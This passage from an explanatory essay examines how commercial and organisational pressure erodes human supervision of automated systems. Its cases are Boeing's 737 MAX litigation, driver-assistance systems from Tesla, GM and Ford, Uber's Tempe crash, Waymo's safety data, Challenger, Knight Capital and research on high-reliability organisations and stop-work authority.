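The criminal case has ended without a conviction. In 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the government by misleading the FAA, but agreed not to prosecute if Boeing paid a settlement and reformed. Prosecutors decided in 2024 that Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the plea deal. In 2025 the department dropped the case in return for a $243.6 million fine, $444.5 million for victims' families and $455 million of spending on compliance, safety and quality, according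 to Newsmax's *Appeals Court Upholds Dismissal of Boeing Criminal Case* (2026). O'Connor thought this deal failed to secure the necessary accountability but ruled that he had no power to block it. WTOP News' *US appeals court denies bid from families of Boeing 737 Max crash* (2026) reports that an appeals court refused to revive the case in March 2026.

O'Connor had earlier accepted that the people killed were legally victims of Boeing's crime. The reasoning, as Paul Cassell explains it in *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026), was that if Boeing had told the FAA the truth, pilots would have received training that would have prevented the crashes. By that reasoning, Boeing's concealment helped cause the crashes, along with the software. Cassell is the families' lawyer, however, and no criminal jury tested the argument against Boeing.

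Civil cases continue. A Chicago jury awarded nearly $50 million in 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who died in the Ethiopian crash. In an interview in Fraternité's *Le jury accorde 50 millions de dollars à la famille d'une femme*, Stumo's mother said the trial did not examine who at Boeing was responsible because the company had accepted liability. *Ill. Jury Awards UN Worker's Family $29M For Boeing Crash* (Wood, 2026) reports that another jury awarded $29 million in August to the family of a United Nations engineer. An appeals court ruled that investors who accuse Boeing of concealing the MAX's safety problems had not met the standard for suing as a class, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Overturns Class Cert. In Boeing Investor Case*.

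These sums make it hard to argue that Boeing cut corners because others would pay for the harm. At the time, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at about $11 million in its cost-benefit analyses, or $3.8 billion for 346 deaths. Boeing's own estimate of its losses was nearly five times that. The discount promised to Southwest was worth about $150 million on the airline's first order of 150 aircraft, less than 1% of those losses. A firm that expected to bear so much of the cost would have had strong reason to take care, even with a rival close behind.

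Boeing's managers probably did not expect these costs. Much of the bill came from the long grounding, which followed only after a second crash. The managers had also assumed that pilots would handle a false activation in seconds. Making a firm pay after an accident deters its managers less when they have convinced themselves that the accident won't happen.

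## What happened when cars began to drive themselves?

An airline pilot trains on each new type of aircraft, and a regulator has to approve the type before it carries passengers. Drivers can use a partly automated car with no training, and US carmakers certify their own vehicles. By about 2013, several companies had cars that could stay in a lane and keep their distance on a highway but still needed a person to catch their mistakes. Google, Tesla and General Motors (GM) each made a different decision about that person's role.

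### Google gives up on partial automation

Google's self-driving car project, now a separate company called Waymo, lent employees cars with an experimental system for highway driving to use on their commutes. It told them to watch the road at all times, and they knew that cameras were filming them. In 2017 John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, said the videos had shown people napping, putting on make-up and using their phones at up to 56 mph. Google abandoned the system and concentrated on cars that would need no driver.

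Krafcik did not say how many employees had behaved like this, and he told the story while Waymo was competing with firms that sold partial automation. But the experiments on complacency would lead us to expect this behaviour.

The highway system could have earned money years before a driverless car did. Google could afford to wait because it made a profit of almost $13 billion in 2013, mostly from advertising. Waymo didn't open a driverless taxi service to the public until 2020, and the division of Google's parent company that includes Waymo has lost billions of dollars a year. A start-up that needed sales could hardly have waited that long.

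### Tesla leaves it to the driver

Tesla had less money to spare, and did not make an annual profit until 2020. In October 2015 it sent Autopilot, which steers within a lane and controls speed, to customers' cars in a software update. Autopilot made the cars more attractive to buyers, and customers' driving gave Tesla data to improve the system. In 2016 Tesla also began selling Full Self-Driving (FSD), a more capable option that it had not finished.

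Drivers were supposed to keep their hands on the wheel, and a sensor checked for the slight turning force of a hand. This is a simple form of driver monitoring, which means checking whether the driver is watching the road or holding the wheel. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2018 that Tesla's engineers had proposed tracking drivers' eyes, but executives had rejected the idea because of its cost and because it might not work or might annoy drivers. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that eye tracking was ineffective and that cost was not the reason. The Model 3 had a camera facing the driver from 2017, but Tesla did not use it for driver monitoring until 2021, so the price of a camera can't be the whole explanation.

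Tesla told owners that Autopilot was for highways with a central divider and no cross traffic, but drivers could switch it on wherever the lane markings were clear enough. In 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot drove into a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, and the Tesla's driver died. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, asked Tesla and other carmakers to make such systems work only in suitable conditions. Sumwalt (2019), in *Highly Automated Vehicles*, told the US Senate that five carmakers had described steps they were taking. Tesla answered that the driver decides where it is acceptable to use the system. In March 2019 another fatal crash happened in very similar circumstances at Delray Beach, also in Florida.

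### General Motors watches the driver

GM announced Super Cruise, its driver-assistance system for highways, in 2014 and planned to release it in 2016, but postponed the launch to 2017 even though Tesla was already selling Autopilot. An infrared camera on the steering column checks where the driver is looking. If the driver looks away for too long, lights flash on the steering wheel, then an alarm sounds, and eventually the car slows to a stop. At launch, Super Cruise worked only on divided highways that GM had mapped in detail.

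The camera also helped GM sell the system. Because it checked drivers' attention, GM could let them take their hands off the wheel, which Tesla did not allow. Consumer Reports ranked Super Cruise above Autopilot in 2018. But GM's caution limited sales. GM first offered Super Cruise on a single expensive Cadillac, and about half a million cars had it by 2025. Tesla had put Autopilot in about two million cars in the United States alone by 2023.

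GM's delay shows that a carmaker can hold back after a rival has launched. But GM made its money from ordinary cars and trucks, so being late with one option did it little harm. The three firms knew about the same problem and about one another but chose different designs, so competition did not determine the choice. How soon each firm needed the sales probably also mattered.

### What a camera can miss

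Ford followed GM with BlueCruise, which also combines hands-free driving with a camera that watches the driver. In early 2024, cars using BlueCruise ran into stationary vehicles on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia and killed three people. Neither the driver nor the car braked in either crash.

NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) found two weaknesses in Ford's driver monitoring. The system warned drivers who looked away for too long, but a brief glance at the road reset the timer, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking at the car's infotainment screen. The system also could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at something in the same line of sight, such as a phone. The Philadelphia driver, who was impaired and speeding, had probably been using a phone. The NTSB (2026) also found that drivers could turn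 off automatic emergency braking while using BlueCruise and set the cruise control up to 20 mph above the speed limit.

Ford said it would seriously consider the recommendations and pointed out that one of the drivers involved was impaired by alcohol, according to AutoGuide's *Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes Caused By System's Glaring Limitations*. Funk (2026) reports in *Why hands-free systems in self-driving cars aren’t actually safer* that the NTSB considers hands-free systems convenient but doesn't think they improve safety, because people rely on them too much and look at their phones and screens instead of the road.

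Super Cruise may be better than BlueCruise at spotting distraction. But the NTSB found that carmakers differ in how they learn about crashes and in how many they report, so we can't tell from public counts whose drivers crash least. Human-centred automation is supposed to keep the operator active. Hands-free driving, the main attraction of both systems, gives the driver less to do, so the camera that monitors the driver has to make up for that inactivity.

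### Uber's crash in Tempe

Uber was developing a fully self-driving car, with a paid operator in the driver's seat during tests. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its modified Volvos hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

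| Seconds before impact | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software labels her a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The label switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software labels her a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It labels her "other" again, partly in the car's path, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second |
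| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds, and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The operator turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the label changed, the software treated Herzberg as a new object and stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was crossing. It also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

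Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software would not brake at full force, or brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but the software did not warn the operator when the delay began.

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but both were off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes weren't able to prioritise one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's path. With its factory system on, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors, but a British research centre also found in track tests that a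 standard car would stop in time or slow down a lot. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and left Volvo's systems on, so it could have solved at least the radar problem earlier.

The operator was streaming a television programme on her phone. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds without a break. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

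About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one. The second operator had sat in the passenger seat and logged events on a laptop. Uber then installed a tablet that made logging simple enough for the driver to do, but the driver occasionally had to look away from the road to use it. Adding a second person did not improve monitoring in Skitka's laboratory experiments, but a second operator in the car would probably have objected to the driver watching the television programme.

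A camera in the car filmed the operator, but Uber's supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody reported a problem. They had still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones between April 2017 and February 2018, so they knew that some operators were not watching the road. The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate defences against complacency as a contributing factor. It also criticised Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

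When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car. It also installed a camera system that alerted the driver and a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. GM had been selling cars with a similar safeguard since the year before the crash.

### Was Uber racing its rivals?

The NTSB blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture and did not list competition among the causes. The most relevant evidence in its report is Uber's explanation that switching to a single operator allowed it to run more test vehicles.

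Other evidence also suggests that Uber thought it was in a race. Travis Kalanick, its chief executive until 2017, told Business Insider in 2016 that Uber would be finished if another company launched a cheaper or better driverless service first. The New York Times reported after the crash that Uber had hoped to start a driverless service by the end of 2018. Uber's cars were struggling to average 13 miles between interventions by the operator, while Waymo's averaged about 5,600 in California. The two companies did not test on the same roads, but a gap that large suggests Uber was far behind.

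Uber therefore halved the number of operators supervising a system that still needed frequent help. This fits the claim that competition makes firms remove human control, but doesn't prove it, because one operator costs less than two and a company with no rivals might have made the same saving. In 2020 Uber transferred its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer.

### What regulators found about Autopilot

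The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car safety regulator, began investigating Autopilot in 2021 after several Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles. It reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for instance because another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not in use. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 crashes, the hazard had been visible for at least five seconds.

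NHTSA identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse of Tesla's Autopilot apparently played a part. It called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on drivers' attention with few restrictions on using the system.

Tesla disagreed with the analysis, but in December 2023 it recalled about two million cars, nearly all of its cars on US roads. A software update made the warnings more prominent and added penalties for drivers who repeatedly ignored them. In April 2024, after 20 crashes involving updated cars, NHTSA began reviewing whether the recall had worked. The agency noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

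Some drivers still don't pay attention. Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026) describes 43 videos, 17 of them from 2026, that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas. Tesla has said that both Autopilot and FSD require fully attentive drivers with their hands on the wheel. The videos show that the safeguards can fail, though not how often drivers fall asleep.

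In March 2026 NHTSA stepped up an investigation of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD, examining nine crashes in which the software had not quickly alerted drivers in fog, glare or other poor visibility. According to the Associated Press' *Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature* (2026), Tesla told the agency that newer software would have prevented three of them. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports that federal records listed three further deadly crashes by November. Those records don't establish that the software was to blame, and Tesla's rivals and customers can learn little from them because parts are blacked out. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents in NHTSA's public file on FSD were fully redacted or were requests from Tesla for redaction.

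### The Benavides verdict

In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla on Autopilot in the Florida Keys when he dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The car went past a stop sign and a red light at about 62 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. It set compensation at about $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla has appealed, arguing that McGee's recklessness caused the crash and that the car had no defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). It also points out that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of speed. Angulo and Benavides's estate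 reply that the jury heard enough evidence to conclude that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The appeal was still pending in November 2026.

The jury's division of blame affects a firm's incentive to take care. Without the punitive damages, Tesla would have paid for only a third of the harm. In the worked example of two competing firms, a firm that bears a third of the harm makes more money by rushing. Punitive damages can raise a firm's share enough that rushing is no longer more profitable, but firms can't easily plan around them because juries seldom award them and judges often reduce them.

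### Does Autopilot prevent more crashes than it causes?

Crash investigations can show how Autopilot fails, but not whether people would be safer without it. Tesla says its customers crash much less often when they use it. For the third quarter of 2025, it reported one crash per 6.36 million miles on Autopilot, compared with a US average of about one every 702,000 miles.

This comparison is misleading because people use Autopilot mainly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Suppose cars crash once per million miles on highways and four times per million on city streets, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles are on highways, Autopilot will have 1.3 crashes per million miles. If 30% of the miles people drive themselves are on highways, they will have 3.1. Autopilot's crash rate would then be 58% lower solely because of where it is used.

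Tesla also counts mainly crashes serious enough to set off airbags or similar restraints, while the national average includes many milder ones. Its cars are newer than average, and their owners differ from other drivers in age and income. When Noah Goodall, a transport researcher in Virginia, adjusted some of Tesla's earlier figures for road type and driver age, Autopilot's apparent advantage disappeared. This means that Tesla's headline figures can't establish a benefit, but Goodall had to use rough public data, so his result doesn't prove that Autopilot is useless or harmful.

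### Are cars safer with no operator?

There is better evidence about Waymo's driverless cars. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, compared them with human drivers in the same cities between 2021 and 2024. Companies had to report even trivial bumps to NHTSA, while people leave about half of their crashes unreported. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger therefore read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. They excluded freeways, where Waymo's cars did not yet drive without a human driver.

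| Crashes per million miles | Waymo, driverless | Human drivers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 |
| All four | 1.28 | 4.06 |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower than that of human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower. Waymo did more than half of its driving in Phoenix, where people crash more often, but its overall crash rate was still 67% lower when the human rates were weighted by Waymo's mileage in each city. The Austin figure is based on only two crashes.

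Some of the difference may come from where and how the cars drove. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, which suggests that its cars spent more time on slow streets. Almost half of the Waymo cars that crashed had nobody inside to injure. The comparison also relies on Waymo's own mileage figures. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it doesn't mean that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

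The study provides little evidence about deaths. Waymo had no fatal crashes in its 50 million driverless miles, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1, with a one-in-three chance of none. Waymo has since driven much further, and in September 2026 it put the reduction in injury crashes at 82%, according to Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026). This is the company's own figure, but it is close to the independent one.

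Waymo's cars are therefore probably safer than the average driver on the streets they serve. The study compared them with ordinary driving, so it doesn't directly show that removing an operator is safer than keeping one who is badly supported. The ideal test would compare the same software with and without a supervisor. Waymo's supervised cars had 25 crashes that met the study's standard, but the company doesn't publish how far they drove.

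Still, a driverless car can work better than a poorly supervised one because nobody has to take over in a hurry. A taxi on a city street can usually stop when it is confused and wait for advice from remote staff. Its designers have to make it handle emergencies alone, whereas Uber's designers could leave them to an operator, who was watching television.

But stopping isn't always safe. In October 2023 another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which GM owned. The car hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. A human driver would probably have realised she was underneath. Billings wanted to keep a person in charge for unforeseen situations like this. Cruise halted its driverless service that month, and GM stopped funding its robotaxis in 2024. Cruise did not publish the mileage needed to calculate its crash rate, so Waymo's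 record may be a poor guide to what happens when other companies remove the driver.

Tesla is now removing drivers as well. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, puts its robotaxi fleet at about 1,000 cars, and the company has developed a model with no steering wheel or pedals. Investors may be pushing Tesla to do this as much as Waymo is, because its car sales have fallen and it wants investors to value its self-driving software. Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo also uses radar and laser sensors, which cost more. If FSD fails to recognise a hazard in fog, an alert driver may still be able to brake in a supervised car, but nobody can brake in a car without controls.

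Waymo also depended on test drivers to reach this point, and they spent years doing the same monotonous job as Uber's. A company that refuses to sell partial automation still has to keep its own test drivers attentive until the car can drive without them, and a race to finish testing gives it a reason to spend less on that.

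## What inside an organisation weakens human control?

It is a company's own managers and engineers who remove safeguards from its products, usually while working to a budget or deadline, and many of them do not see this as a decision about safety. Uber, for example, said it had cut the operators in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Organisations with no rivals make similar choices, so it is hard to say how much competition adds.

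### Drifting towards a limit nobody can see

The best-known account of how this happens is *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997), by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen. He pictured the possible ways of doing a job as lying inside three limits. Beyond the first, the work costs so much that the firm fails, beyond the second, it demands more effort than staff will accept, and beyond the third, it can end in an accident.

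Managers ask for lower costs to avoid financial losses, and staff find easier methods to keep their workload manageable. Both pressures move work closer to the limit of safe operation. People constantly try small variations and keep the ones that save money or effort. They know roughly where the financial and workload limits are, because the accounts show losses and tired staff complain, but they often can't see the safety limit until they have crossed it.

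Several layers of protection make the third limit even harder to see. Suppose an operator, a second reviewer and an automatic cut-off each independently miss one serious fault in ten. Together they miss one in 1,000. If a manager drops the reviewer, the other two miss one in 100, ten times as many. But with ten serious faults a year, the manager still has about a 74% chance of seeing no accident in three years.

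One of Rasmussen's cases was the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which left the Belgian port of Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. Lorry firms had sent overweight loads, passenger managers had let too many people aboard, and operations managers had rushed crews. Each group was trying to save money or time, and none could see how its choices combined with the others'. The captain could not see the doors from the bridge, and the company had turned down captains' requests for an indicator light.

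The production pressure behind such accidents, meaning pressure to meet schedule, cost or output targets, can come from a government as well as from a competitor. Rasmussen blamed the accidents on pressure to cut costs in an "aggressive, competitive environment", but one of his examples was Chernobyl, a Soviet reactor with no commercial rival. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies accident research to AI, describes how the plant delayed a safety test into the night because nearby factories needed power to meet their quotas. The late shift did not recognise the danger this created.

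Rasmussen built the model from accident reports and field studies, and did not measure how fast organisations drift or how often they correct themselves. He proposed showing people where the limit is and letting them practise working near it. Safety campaigns work only while they continue, and when engineers add a margin of safety, people may use it up by working faster.

### How a fault comes to seem normal

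The space shuttle Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing seven astronauts. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a booster rocket, letting hot gas escape. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had advised against launching because the morning was forecast to be cold. Most people concluded that NASA's managers had broken the agency's rules and knowingly gambled to keep to the schedule.

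The sociologist Diane Vaughan had earlier argued that competition and scarcity push organisations into breaking rules, and she expected to find this at NASA. But in *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) recalls that more than a year into the research, she checked three of the most controversial decisions against NASA's procedures and found that the managers had followed the rules.

Vaughan (1998), in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, describes how engineers came to accept increasing damage to the space shuttle's boosters. They treated the first damage as a sign of increased risk, analysed it, fixed what looked like a local cause, and classed the remaining risk as acceptable. The next flights often had no damage. When worse damage appeared, the engineers compared it with what they had already accepted, so they accepted a little more each time. Vaughan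 called this the normalisation of deviance.

People outside the group did not stop it. The shuttle had 60 million parts, so senior reviewers had to rely on what each group told them about its own parts. Halting flights for long tests would have taken time and money. Following every procedure also reassured the engineers that their assessments were sound. On the last night before launch, the contractor's engineers hurried to reach a decision before midnight, when expensive launch preparations would begin. Their charts contained errors, which NASA's managers harshly criticised.

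Vaughan had unusually good evidence, including more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and interviews by government investigators. The claim that production pressure shaped people's judgement before they consciously weighed anything is harder to test, because almost any decision to keep flying would fit it. But something similar happened again when NASA grew used to foam breaking off the shuttle's fuel tank, until a piece fatally damaged Columbia in 2003.

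NASA's engineers and Boeing's managers each underestimated a risk. In the worked example of two competing firms, such a mistake can cancel the effect of liability. A firm that bears all the harm from rushing takes care if it expects that harm to be 30. If it wrongly estimates the harm at 3, rushing looks more profitable than taking care by 22.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders. The exchange had proposed the programme the previous October, but the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved it only on July 3, less than a month before its August 1 start. The SEC describes what followed in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

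Knight had to change SMARS, a system that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Its eight servers still held an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step elsewhere and did not retest the function. The new software reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. This was safe only if Knight removed the old code from every server, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work.

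From 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. When the market opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders to fill customers' orders, and it kept sending orders after those were filled. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second.

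The technology team looked for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new software from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those too. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million, about $10 million for each minute of the failure.

| People involved | What they had | What they lacked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Technician installing the software | Eight servers to update | A second person to check the work |
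| Staff receiving the emails | 97 messages naming the old function | Any sign that the messages were urgent |
| Senior staff watching the risk monitor | A view of positions growing fast | An alarm, the account's limit on screen, and the source of the trades |
| Technology team | Access to the servers | A rule for when to disconnect SMARS |

The account that collected the unwanted trades had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it, and the unwanted positions reached about $6.65 billion. Knight knew how to build such a control, because one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they lost too much.

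Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly used test data in the live market. It fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. NASA's engineers had similarly treated booster damage as a series of separate local faults.

The deadline is only weak evidence that competition caused the failure. Knight may have feared losing orders to other brokers if it wasn't ready on the first day, but the SEC did not find that Knight skipped checks to save time. Some of the safeguards had been missing for years, and a second technician could have checked eight servers quickly, so another month would have helped only if someone had used it to look for problems.

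Knight also bore the cost itself. It paid a $12 million penalty on top of its trading loss (SEC, 2013). It needed an emergency investment within days of that loss and merged with another trading firm the following year. Knight more likely underestimated the risk than expected others to pay for it.

### What managers count

A firm can count its orders and product releases every day, but it can't count accidents that didn't happen, which are the main result of good supervision. This matters because, as the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991, stronger rewards for a task the employer can measure draw an employee's effort away from one it can't.

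Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026), in *When Not to Automate*, report that firms usually calculate the return on automation from cost per transaction, processing time and error rates, and leave out the loss of know-how and of people who could take over if the system failed. The researchers, who work at the bank Santander's AI laboratory, propose scoring these losses before a firm decides to automate. They tested the method on simplified job profiles with weights chosen by their own experts, so the test does not show how often counting these losses would change a firm's decision.

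Measuring a risk helps only if managers accept bad results. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found in a test that rising interest rates would hurt its bonds. The bank responded by changing its model's assumptions. About two and a half years later, it sold bonds at a loss, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and the bank collapsed.

### Who pays for a saving

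Suppose a manager saves $200,000 a year by dropping a second reviewer, and this adds a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a loss as large as Knight's. The expected cost to the company is $460,000 a year, more than twice the saving. But the saving appears in the manager's budget, while the loss would fall mainly on shareholders. A team can therefore have a reason to drop safeguards even in a firm that pays for all the harm it causes.

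The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 shows this division between the people who benefit from savings and the people who deal with the consequences. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, recounts that workers had instructions to test valves in a way that saved plant managers time and money. Two days before the accident, someone left valves closed after a test, which cut off backup cooling water. The night shift then had to handle the emergency without knowing the valves were closed. Boeing's managers similarly avoided simulator training that airline pilots turned out to need.

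### Specialists who arrive late

Human factors specialists study how people use machines. If they join a project after engineers have decided what the machine will do and measure, they can reword an alarm or improve the training but can rarely give a task back to the operator.

At Three Mile Island, the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level. Operators inferred it from a misleading reading elsewhere and shut off pumps that the plant needed. The presidential commission on the accident called for more attention to human factors. The US nuclear regulator set up a human factors division in 1980, when dozens of reactors were already running.

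Compliance staff can be in the same position. The SEC noted in Knight's case that the New York Stock Exchange's compliance department had no part in designing or running the exchange's market data systems. Knight's own compliance department reviewed the firm's controls in 2011, but it mostly listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. These cases show that specialists can arrive too late to influence a design, but not how much safer the design would have been if they had been involved earlier.

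### The supervisor who takes the blame

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for an operator who takes the blame when a system they only partly controlled fails, which protects the technology's reputation.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. The manufacturer already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but US news reports concentrated on the pilots. Under certification standards, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so any failure in the handover after that counts as the pilot's.

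Within days of Uber's crash in Tempe, the local police chief said Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors did not charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Some of the blame was fair, because the operator had been watching television. But if operators take most of the blame, a firm has less reason to support them better and may keep a nominal supervisor because it is cheaper than an effective one. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) raises the same concern about medicine, where a doctor who follows a wrong AI recommendation risks bearing all the liability, partly because the nearest person is often the easiest to sue.

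Evidence on whom people blame is mixed. Elish chose a few cases to illustrate the idea, including one that went the other way. In the 1980s, a software error made the Therac-25 radiation machine give patients massive overdoses, and people blamed the manufacturer rather than the technicians. In the experiments in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018), people often blamed a machine driver about as much as a human in the same role. The 2020 journal version reported that people blamed the machine less if both it and the human had made mistakes, which is the situation Elish describes.

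*Blaming Humans and Machines* (2023) concludes that people generally blame AI systems less than humans, but *The AI Double Standard* (2024) cites studies in which people blamed self-driving cars more. The jury in the Benavides case assigned a third of the responsibility to Tesla and two-thirds to the driver, so a human supervisor may reduce a company's share of the blame without eliminating it. This doesn't prove that companies keep supervisors to reduce their blame, and Elish acknowledges that the effect can be accidental.

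### Organisations that stay careful

Some organisations do dangerous work under pressure and have few accidents. According to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*, three researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, began studying such organisations in 1984, including nuclear power stations, air traffic control and aircraft carriers. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) judged that flying from carriers had the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of the activities they studied, but even the lowest-ranking people had authority to suspend operations.

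Staff in what researchers call high-reliability organisations treat small irregularities as warnings, check one another's work, and investigate failures to improve the system rather than to find a culprit. The US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, so dangerous work can become much safer. But these habits can't explain the whole drop, because by 2015 the Navy also had fewer aircraft and better ships and jets.

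The Berkeley researchers chose organisations that already had good records, which makes it hard to tell whether the organisations' habits prevented accidents. Another organisation might have had the same habits and suffered a disaster, but the study would have excluded it. A better test would choose organisations by their habits, then follow their accident records. *Organizing for Reliability* adds that the original research covered parts of larger organisations, which may not have been typical of the whole.

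Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) also object that reliability is different from safety, because an accident can happen when every component works as designed. An aircraft carrier is a poor model for a competing firm, since its captain can cancel flights in peacetime without losing customers.

The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963. It then introduced SUBSAFE, a programme that requires proof that a submarine can keep water out and recover from flooding, and has lost only one since, the USS Scorpion in 1968. Kroll and colleagues report that the Navy had cut safety work from Scorpion's overhaul to return it to service sooner. Investigators never established why it sank, so its loss is weak evidence that rushing is dangerous. The drop in losses after SUBSAFE is stronger evidence that strict checks work, although submarine design improved too.

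### The right to stop

Many industries give workers stop-work authority. *Bargaining for Stop Work Authority to Prevent Injuries and Save Lives* (Sallman and Engler, 2022), a United Steelworkers publication, defines it as the right to stop unsafe work until someone has investigated and dealt with the hazard. Safety+Health reports that some workers don't use it because they fear punishment or know that another department would have to make up the lost production.

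*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes a three-month study of a water utility in which one researcher rode with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs, usually by handing them to another crew. They found this easy when they could treat it as the best way to get the job done. Safety procedures made crews think about stopping but seldom led them to stop, because the next crew would probably face the same problem.

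Havinga and colleagues concluded that employers can encourage workers to stop work by giving them another way to finish the job, and questioned whether formal policies and assertiveness training are the best support. They studied what makes stopping easy at one utility and did not measure accidents, so their evidence does not show how much stopping improves safety. They also pointed out that a stop-work policy creates a duty to stop, which lets an employer hold workers responsible if they carry on and an accident follows.

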